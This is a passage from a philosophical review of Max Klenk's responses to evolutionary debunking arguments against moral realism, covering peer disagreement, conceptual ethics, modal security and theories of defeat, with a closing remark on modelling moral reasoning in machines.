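This is impressive, but it does not mean that all 60 societies endorsed all seven behaviours, since there was evidence for an average of only 4.4 per society. Curry and colleagues found approval of respecting property in 54 societies and of helping kin in 47, but approval of dividing disputed resources in only nine. They attributed many of the gaps to thin ethnographies, because societies with more material showed approval of more of the behaviours. That is plausible, but missing evidence does not show that a society agreed. *Gods are watching and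 so what?* (2023), a study of belief in punishing gods, lists systematically missing data among the common faults of research on coded ethnographies, along with unrepresentative samples and outdated coding schemes. The last two faults seem less serious here, because Curry and colleagues used a sample designed to be representative and coded the texts afresh.

The categories are also broad. Reciprocity includes both taking revenge for an injury and forgiving people who apologise, so a society that admires vengeance and one that admires forgiveness would both count as approving of reciprocity, although they disagree about what to do when somebody wrongs you. Respect for property includes not stealing "from your group at least", which leaves open whether you may steal from outsiders. Curry and colleagues could not measure how strongly people held these values or how they resolved conflicts between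 them, but they had the impression that societies ranked them differently, with some putting family before group and others putting group before family.

The psychologist Paul Bloom, in a comment published with the study, praised the data but doubted that they support a complete theory of morality. He argued that people everywhere also care about sex and the treatment of the dead, and that nobody outraged at a man for having sex with a pig is upset because he is a bad cooperator. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* (2021) also objects that the theory neglects disgust and moral concern with purity. These objections matter less to Klenk, because his argument needs some shared moral beliefs, not a theory of all of them.

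A bigger problem for Klenk is that the study did not test his platitudes. It did not measure whether people think pain is bad or survival is good, although a society that denied either would be surprising. It is much less obvious that every society believes we have rights because we are reflective beings. That is a philosophical theory about the source of rights, and many people who believe in rights would reject it.

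### Are platitudes enough?

Even if everyone accepts the platitudes, realists may want to defend more than the platitudes. Klenk had sketched his dilemma a few months earlier in the paper on third-factor explanations. There he accepted that realists can't retreat to a few basic beliefs, but in *Evolution and Moral Disagreement* he says that defending some moral beliefs is enough.

It is enough to answer a debunker who claims that no moral belief is justified, which was Klenk's aim. But somebody who knows only that survival is somewhat good and pain usually bad can't work out whether to eat meat or turn in a brother who has committed a crime. In the earlier sketch, Klenk thought it plausible that people who evolved where resources were plentiful would have different beliefs about property. If such people are our peers, a conciliationist should suspend judgement about property rights, and similar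 reasoning may apply to much else that realists hope to know.

### Remote scenarios

Debunkers could instead appeal to people who evolved very differently from us, perhaps something like Darwin's hive-bee people. Klenk says that to show these people would disagree with us about moral platitudes, debunkers must assume that evolution shapes moral intuitions so thoroughly that a different evolutionary past would produce different moral beliefs. Otherwise, realists could reply that these people would still believe, for example, that pain is bad.

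Klenk compares the forces that shaped our moral intuitions (the inputs) with those that shaped the intuitions of people who might have evolved differently. He also compares the two groups' resulting moral beliefs (the outputs). The inputs can be the same or different, and so can the outputs, which gives four combinations. In the two where the outputs are the same, there is no disagreement.

If other creatures had the same inputs as us but reached different moral beliefs, we would seem to have a real dispute between peers. But that could happen only if the process were partly random, and the debunker's hypothesis is that evolution determines moral beliefs systematically. If we did meet such creatures, Klenk thinks we should suspect that they meant something different by their moral words.

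In the remaining combination, the one evolutionary theory makes plausible, both inputs and outputs differ. If some people's ancestors had left more descendants by sacrificing some of their children, those people might feel a warm glow when they think about sacrificing a child. They would disagree with us, but Klenk counts intuitions as evidence, so they would have different evidence and would not be our peers in the narrow sense.

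A referee objected that Klenk's argument would disqualify too many people as peers. Two expert mathematicians might disagree about Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, because they have different mathematical intuitions. By Klenk's reasoning they wouldn't be peers, and neither would two moral philosophers who disagree about abortion because they have different intuitions about a case. Klenk replies that this is a problem only for the narrow notion of a peer, or for the view that intuitions are the only evidence in such cases. He adds that his argument also works on the broad notion.

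The reply relies mostly on the broad notion. By Klenk's own account, Bogardus says our counterparts have evidence of the same type and quality, which does not require the same evidence. Mogensen never claimed that they did. The philosopher William Tolhurst had gone further in 1987, arguing that two people are alike in every relevant respect if they share their non-moral beliefs and reason equally well. On that view, a difference in moral intuitions would not stop them from being peers.

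### Homo sapiens peregrinus

For the broad notion, Klenk invents a species called *Homo sapiens peregrinus*, "the strange man", which accepts none of our moral platitudes, such as that pain is bad, that survival is good, and that one shouldn't cause unnecessary harm.

Mogensen holds that if we trust our own intuitions without independent proof, we owe the same default trust to others. Klenk accepts this but says we can lose that trust in others. He thinks we would still trust Neanderthals, who plausibly cared for their families, valued survival and avoided pain. We share nothing like this with Peregrinus, so we need some other reason to think it is as likely as we are to be right about morality.

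Intelligence is not a good enough reason. We don't put people on ethics committees for being good at chess, and someone clever enough to see that an act would hurt you may not care. Forming moral beliefs by the same method as we do, namely intuition, might be another reason, but Peregrinus's intuitions have different causes, and its conclusions are so different from ours that we should doubt whether the method is the same. Klenk compares a friend who announces that your share of the lunch bill is $444, when the whole meal almost certainly cost less than $100. You would think your friend was joking, not that they had made a mistake in arithmetic.

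The lunch example works because you know roughly what lunch costs. In the dispute with Peregrinus, we can rely only on the disputed moral beliefs themselves, and Peregrinus could use the same reasoning to dismiss us. Conciliationists usually forbid this kind of reasoning because it would let anyone dismiss a critic for disagreeing. Klenk can reply that debunkers grant that our moral beliefs start out justified, and that even some leading conciliationists think disagreement may lose its force when two people have almost no common ground.

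Even so, he has shown at best that we have no basis for comparing ourselves with Peregrinus, not that Peregrinus is more likely to be wrong. Whether that helps realists depends on who has the burden of proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sarah McGrath's principle that your belief is not knowledge if someone denies it and you have no more reason to think them mistaken than yourself. If McGrath is right, being unable to compare ourselves with Peregrinus would be enough to prevent the beliefs we disagree about from being knowledge. But McGrath uses the principle only against beliefs about contested matters such as capital punishment, and does not count people with very unusual views as peers.

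Klenk doubts that evolution could produce a case as extreme as total disagreement. A species that shared some of our platitudes and rejected others would be more plausible, and could count as a peer. But its disagreement would threaten only the beliefs it rejected, just as physicists can disagree about some questions without casting doubt on all of physics.

A debunker might combine several partial disagreements. Suppose Peregrinus now accepts only half of the platitudes and another species, *Homo sapiens cerritulus* ("the mad man"), accepts only the other half, so that each platitude is rejected by one of them. Klenk replies that moral beliefs depend on one another ecologically, so a species that differed from us on half of the platitudes would probably differ on the rest too. He adds that agreeing on some platitudes may not be enough to make a species our peer, and admits that his case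 is not conclusive.

I think this is the weakest part of the argument. Debunkers could imagine many species instead of two, each of which rejects only one or two platitudes. Darwin's bee people would kill their brothers, but nothing in the story suggests that they would stop thinking pain is bad. To rule out all such cases, Klenk would have to show that the platitudes depend on one another so closely that rejecting one means rejecting nearly all of them.

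### Disputes about words

In *Moral realism, disagreement, and conceptual ethics*, Klenk (2021) discusses a problem about what moral words mean. R. M. Hare imagined a missionary who uses "good" to praise gentle people, and cannibals who use their word for "good" to praise people who collect scalps. Realists think that moral sentences express beliefs. But if the two sides apply their words so differently, a charitable interpreter may conclude that the words mean different things, in which case the beliefs do not conflict. Yet the two sides plainly seem to disagree. Non-cognitivists, who think moral judgements express attitudes or plans instead of beliefs, can easily explain the disagreement as a clash of attitudes.

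Klenk offers realists another explanation, which combines two ideas. The first is that we have moral words because they help us cooperate, which extends to language the theory that Curry and colleagues tested. (Klenk describes their study as covering six behaviours and leaves out respect for property, where the one unfavourable judgement occurred.) The second comes from David Plunkett and Tim Sundell, who argue that many disputes are really about how we should use a word. For example, people argue over whether to call a practice "torture" because the law will ban it if the label is accepted.

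Two people in such a dispute may disagree about whether the practice should be banned, or they may share an aim and disagree about whether using the word in this way would achieve it. Klenk expects the second kind of disagreement to be common, because people generally want to cooperate. They can then disagree fiercely while meaning different things by "good", much as friends who all want to eat a steak can argue about how to cook it. Realists could therefore explain the sense of conflict without borrowing from non-cognitivism.

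Klenk argues only that both ideas, if true, would explain some moral disagreements, although he believes they would explain most or all. He concedes that a moral disagreement may remain after the parties agree on how to use the word, and he wants to test the proposal against anthropologists' detailed case studies. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* raises the related difficulty that if people disagree about how they *should* use a word, Hare's problem may come up again for "should".

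Klenk could answer that "should" here just means "would best help us cooperate", which is a factual matter. This works only if the parties agree about who should cooperate with whom, and the cannibals presumably don't want to cooperate with the people they scalp. The answer also creates a problem for realists, because it preserves the disagreement only by changing what it is about. Opponents in the abortion debate think they are arguing about whether abortion is wrong, not about which use of "wrong" would help people get along.

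### Disagreement as a symptom

Klenk's dilemma is aimed at people who think that disagreement itself removes justification. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* lists Olle Risberg and Folke Tersman among several philosophers who argue instead that disagreement may reveal that our ways of forming moral beliefs are unreliable. If other people use the same methods as you and reach the opposite conclusion, you could easily have reached it too, so even if you are right, you are right partly by luck.

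Risberg and Tersman need to show only that people in the best conditions for moral inquiry would not all arrive at the truth, because then even the best position human beings can reach is not good enough to secure it. They don't need to show that these people would go on disagreeing. If conciliationism is true, perfectly careful people who disagreed would suspend judgement, and the disagreement would end.

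This argument starts with actual people, so Klenk can't answer it by saying that Peregrinus is not our peer. His 2021 proposal is more useful against it, because a disagreement about a word doesn't show that either person has failed to discover a moral truth. But he would need to show that most persistent moral disputes are about words, and he has argued only that some may be.

The agreement that Curry and colleagues found does not settle the matter either. If natural selection would have made everyone approve of helping relatives whether or not it is good, their approval is no evidence that we can recognise moral truths.

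## What it takes to undermine a belief, and the bearing on machines (2018 to 2026)

If merely possible disagreement doesn't undermine our moral beliefs, debunkers must explain how else evolution could undermine them. In the last chapter of his dissertation, Klenk argues that the usual accounts of undermining don't help, because they either assume that realism is false or fail to show that evolution undermines moral beliefs. He concludes that debunkers need a new account of undermining.

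### Believing that you have a defeater

In *Objectivist conditions for defeat and evolutionary debunking arguments*, Klenk (2019) argues that a debunking argument needs to do more than persuade. If a bad argument by Joyce convinces you that your moral beliefs are unjustified, that alone doesn't make them unjustified. Klenk's dissertation explains that the opposite view would make justification too easy to come by, since you could protect any belief by deciding that the evidence against it was itself defeated. Michael Bergmann and Alvin Plantinga add a condition about what an idealised thinker would take to be defeated, but Klenk argues that the combined view gives inconsistent verdicts in some cases. He concludes that whether a belief is defeated must depend on something other than what anyone takes to defeat it, and adds that existing objective accounts of defeat don't support debunking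 arguments.

Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019), in *Modal Security*, agree that an irrational belief in a defeater isn't a defeater. They imagine Morris, a philosophy student who reads Joyce's book and becomes a moral sceptic. If Morris trusts Joyce's expert testimony that moral beliefs don't track the truth, he may well have a defeater, because even misleading testimony can undermine a belief. But Joyce might instead persuade him of a mistaken theory of justification. Morris would then resemble a student who reads Descartes, decides that justification requires infallibility, and stops believing that he has hands, although that belief was justified all along.

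### Sensitivity, safety and modal security

Clarke-Doane and Baras defend an objective condition on undermining that uses two notions from the theory of knowledge, sensitivity and safety. Your belief is sensitive if you would not have held it had it been false. It is safe if you could not easily have had a false belief on the question. Both definitions assume you use the method you actually used.

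In Klenk's factory example, white wedges would also have looked red under the lamp, so learning about the lamp gives you reason to doubt that your belief is sensitive. If you learn instead that you took a pill that unpredictably makes people believe either a claim or its opposite, you have reason to doubt that your belief is safe, because you could easily have ended up with the opposite one.

The method matters because of cases like one from Robert Nozick. A grandmother sees that her grandson looks well and believes that he is. If he had been ill, his parents would have kept him away and told her he was fine, and she would have believed them. But she would then have relied on their word instead of her eyes, so this doesn't count against the belief she formed by looking. Safety also depends on whether the method gives correct answers to similar questions. If you calculate tips with bad rules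 that happen to give the right answer for 20% of $9.98, your answer is still unsafe because the rules would give wrong answers for other bills.

According to the principle of modal security, information undermines a belief only if it gives you reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or safe. Clarke-Doane and Baras give two main reasons to accept it. First, evidence that undermines a belief without suggesting that it is false must show that the belief lacks some other important feature, and the leading candidates include safety and sensitivity. Second, the principle fits clear cases of undermining, such as the lamp and the pill.

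### Why the principle protects realists

Debunkers say we can explain our moral beliefs without assuming that any of them are true. Realists can accept this and ask why it should make anyone doubt that the beliefs are sensitive or safe.

Realists usually hold that two situations alike in every non-moral respect must be alike morally. On this view, basic moral claims that link non-moral features to moral ones, such as that survival is at least somewhat good, could not have been false if they are true. On the standard theory of "if it had been" statements, any such statement with an impossible "if" clause counts as true. So it is trivially true that we would not have believed survival was good if it hadn't been, which makes the belief sensitive.

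The belief also seems safe. Since the truth could not have been different, we could easily have been wrong only if we could easily have believed something else. But debunkers themselves say that evolution pushed us towards such beliefs whether or not they were true, and creatures who evolved in slightly different circumstances would probably share them. So if a basic moral belief is true, a stronger evolutionary influence makes it safer.

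Clarke-Doane and Baras treat beliefs about particular people differently, because these beliefs don't concern necessary truths. If Hitler had not been wicked, he would have differed in some non-moral way, such as in what he did, so we would presumably have judged him differently. These beliefs therefore seem sensitive too, and not just trivially.

A debunker could object that if, impossibly, survival had not been good, we would still have believed that it was. Klenk replies that testing beliefs against impossible cases would threaten far too many of them. If atoms arranged in the shape of a table did not make a table, we would presumably still believe that they did, but this is no reason to stop believing in tables.

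Clarke-Doane and Baras also test the principle against possible counterexamples. In one, Sara has always believed that incest is wrong even when it harms nobody. She reflects on this belief during an ethics course, finds no reason to hold it, and becomes agnostic. She seems to have lost her justification without thinking about safety or sensitivity. They answer that someone who believes things without reason could easily be wrong, so Sara did find the kind of reason for doubt that the principle requires.

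They take more seriously the beliefs that we were bound to hold and that are necessarily true, which are the kind in Klenk's counterexample. They divide these alleged counterexamples into two groups. In the first, the belief has clearly been undermined, but it is also easier to show that the principle allows for this. In the second, the principle is harder to defend, but the case is so hard to imagine that our intuitions about it are unclear.

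### Klenk's argument against modal security

In *Debunking, Epistemic Achievement, and Undermining Defeat*, Klenk (2022) responds to Clarke-Doane and Baras, who hold that evidence can defeat a belief only if it gives you reason to doubt that the belief meets the conditions for knowledge. Klenk argues that they should also accept the converse, that learning that a justified belief is not knowledge defeats it. Otherwise they would have to explain why meeting these conditions protects a belief from defeat but failing to meet them doesn't undermine it. They would also have to allow people to think "p, but I do not know whether p", which he considers irrational.

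This step is doubtful, and a case in Klenk's own dissertation counts against it. Sherlock Holmes has good evidence that Moriarty committed a crime, but not enough to know it. Klenk says there that telling Holmes this should not undercut his justification. He treats the moral case differently because Holmes could still come to know, whereas we might learn that moral knowledge is impossible for us. But the 2022 principle isn't restricted to cases where knowledge is impossible, so it seems to require Holmes to drop his belief as soon as he learns that he doesn't know. On Clarke-Doane's less drastic view, you should give up the belief that you know but keep the original belief.

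The dissertation relied instead on Timothy Williamson's view that you should believe something only if you know it. Klenk called the resulting account the "etiquette conception" of defeat, by analogy with table manners. Some people eat only to satisfy their hunger, while others think it matters that they eat properly. Similarly, some philosophers think a belief only has to be true in a way that isn't accidental, while others think it must amount to knowledge. In Klenk's example, someone at a seminar insists on the conclusion of a famous philosopher's sound argument, which they have memorised without fully grasping. Klenk says they should give the conclusion up. But we may object only to their insisting on it, not to their believing it on good authority.

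In the 2022 paper, Klenk next draws on the achievement view, which holds that knowledge is success that comes from ability. Hitting a bullseye, for example, is an achievement only if the archer does it through skill rather than luck. Klenk adopts Duncan Pritchard's modest version, which requires your cognitive ability to contribute significantly to your having a true belief. This allows for learning from other people, because judging when to rely on what they tell you takes some ability.

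Klenk then argues that a belief can be safe and sensitive without being an achievement. He begins with Karl Schafer's story of a prince who believes, out of arrogance, that he is the strongest boy of his age in Paris. He is right, but only because his father has decreed that no stronger boy may live in the city, and the secret police enforce the decree very effectively. The prince could not easily have been wrong, but he doesn't seem to know that he is the strongest.

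The prince's belief is about a contingent matter, so Klenk gives him a sister whose beliefs are about necessary truths. She believes everything in her green book because she loves the colour green. Her father, the king, allows only true mathematical statements into the book, and his mathematicians never make a mistake. He can also predict which book she will like, so if she had preferred a red one, he would have taken the same care with that. Her beliefs are sensitive because mathematical truths are necessary, and safe because of the king's precautions. But her own abilities contribute almost nothing to her being right, so on the achievement view her beliefs aren't knowledge.

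One could object that her real method is to trust whatever she finds attractive, which is not a safe way to form beliefs. Klenk replies that nobody has a settled account of how to tell methods apart, and that the realist's claim that moral beliefs are safe depends on equally contestable judgements.

In the moral case, necessity and evolution together play the king's role. Basic moral truths could not have been false, and evolution made it inevitable that we would believe them. If we learn that nothing else explains why our moral beliefs are true, we learn that they are not knowledge, and so we should give them up. We should do so even though we have no reason to doubt that they are safe or sensitive, so modal security is false.

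It is less clear what the princess should do when she learns about the king, because she also learns that expert mathematicians have checked every sentence. That is a far better reason to believe the book than its colour. She should stop relying on the colour, but she can go on believing the sentences because the mathematicians checked them. This is compatible with Klenk's view, since the dissertation says it is about the reasons for which a person actually holds a belief, not whether other good reasons are available. But then the example doesn't show that she has to end up without her beliefs.

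Unlike the princess, realists have no mathematicians to assure them that their beliefs are true, so they can infer that their moral beliefs are safe only by assuming that those beliefs are true. This puts them in a worse position than hers. Klenk wants debunkers to stop worrying about whether moral beliefs are accurate, which he calls "alethic anxiety", but this worry still seems to explain much of the difference between the two cases.

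### What a debunker must still show

Klenk's earlier papers criticised several ways of making the debunking argument work. In the 2022 paper he defends one way it could succeed, but he doesn't claim that it does. His dissertation says debunkers would have to establish that learning that a belief isn't knowledge can undermine the belief, that knowledge requires ability, and that the best evolutionary explanation shows our moral beliefs to be insufficiently connected to our abilities.

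An evolutionary origin doesn't by itself show this lack of connection, since our eyes also evolved and we see well. Ernest Sosa describes an ability as a disposition that makes success likely in normal conditions. If evolution gave us a stable disposition to believe moral truths, we seem to have an ability by this definition. Klenk recognises the problem and asks why the safety of our moral beliefs should make us doubt our capacities when it could just as well confirm them. He discusses whether evolution shows that we lack such an ability in a separate chapter, *Virtue Epistemology and Evolutionary Debunking of Morality* (2022).

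A debunker might answer that our eyes respond to colours, whereas nothing in our moral thinking responds to moral facts. Robust realists would then appeal to intuition or reflection, and the two sides would again disagree about whether realists must explain how these give us access to moral facts.

Klenk thinks realists also have reason to welcome his account, because otherwise nothing could undermine their basic moral beliefs, and most philosophers today think any belief is open to revision. This overstates the problem, because a pill that scrambles people's moral beliefs can undermine those beliefs even under modal security. Someone who took the pill could easily have believed the opposite. Modal security protects a belief in a necessary truth only if we have no reason to think we could easily have got it wrong.

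### Defeat that trickles up

Korman and Locke (2023), in *Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking*, answer defenders of modal security without relying on any theory of knowledge as achievement. They accept a weak version of the principle, on which information undermines a belief only if it leaves you unjustified in thinking that the belief is safe and sensitive. They think this version is very plausible but doesn't stop debunkers.

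Suppose Dan believes that promises create obligations, and wants to show that this belief is safe, meaning that he could not easily have been wrong. He reasons that promises necessarily create obligations and that evolution would have made him believe so anyway. But his first premise is itself a moral belief. Korman and Locke say that "defeat trickles up", because if learning that moral facts don't explain our moral beliefs undermines all of them, Dan loses this premise and with it his reason to think his belief is safe.

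Realists could strengthen the principle so that undermining a belief requires positive evidence that it is not safe or not sensitive. This would block debunkers, who claim only to take away our reasons for thinking that moral beliefs are safe. But Korman and Locke argue that the stronger principle faces counterexamples, including one from Clarke-Doane and Baras themselves, who have since adopted a more complicated version. Korman and Locke consider that version too weak to stop debunkers.

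This answer is simpler than Klenk's and avoids the problem about Holmes. It also exposes a weakness in his concession to realists that some moral beliefs are true. Klenk assumes this because he thinks the debunking challenge would otherwise turn into general scepticism. But debunkers can grant that moral beliefs start out justified without letting realists rely on their truth once the challenge is raised.

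Korman and Locke have shown only that modal security is no obstacle to debunking. They still have to show that the lack of an explanatory connection between moral facts and moral beliefs is a defeater, a claim they defended with their example of the Martians and the protons. Klenk objects that they don't say in enough detail what the connection must be. He also argues that some other explanatory accounts would make realists' moral beliefs unjustified from the start, leaving nothing to undermine. That objection doesn't seem to apply to Korman and Locke, who say that you lose your justification when you justifiably come to believe that the connection is missing.

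Korman and Locke's principle has proved difficult to formulate. *Genealogical Defeat and Ontological Sparsity* gives an example that suits their approach. You seem to remember eating a durian for breakfast, and a friend tells you that she saw you take a drug that causes vivid false memories of eating unusual fruit. You should give up the belief, plausibly because you no longer think that a durian explains your memory. But an earlier version of the principle required people to withhold any belief that they took to have no explanatory connection with the relevant facts. Some philosophers believe that there are no unicorns, but also that there are no negative facts to make this true. The paper argues that the earlier version would wrongly make this combination of views irrational for everyone. Korman and Locke have given up that version, and the paper proposes an alternative to their new one.

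Guzmán (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Evolutionary Debunking*, concludes that very different debunking arguments fail because they all draw conclusions about justification from the causal history of beliefs without an adequate philosophical account of how the two are connected. Klenk's account of achievement and Korman and Locke's explanatory requirement are both attempts to provide one.

### Moral reasoning in machines

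At the end of his dissertation, Klenk briefly suggests connecting his account of defeat with attempts to model moral reasoning in machines. His example is OSCAR, a project of the philosopher John Pollock. Pollock's work on defeaters shaped the orthodox view that an undermining defeater must cast doubt on whether a belief is true, and OSCAR relies on that view. Klenk thinks it would be fruitful to ask whether the etiquette conception could help model moral reasoning more appropriately. A programmer who took up the suggestion would need to decide what counts as the machine's own cognitive ability, a question philosophers have not settled even for people.
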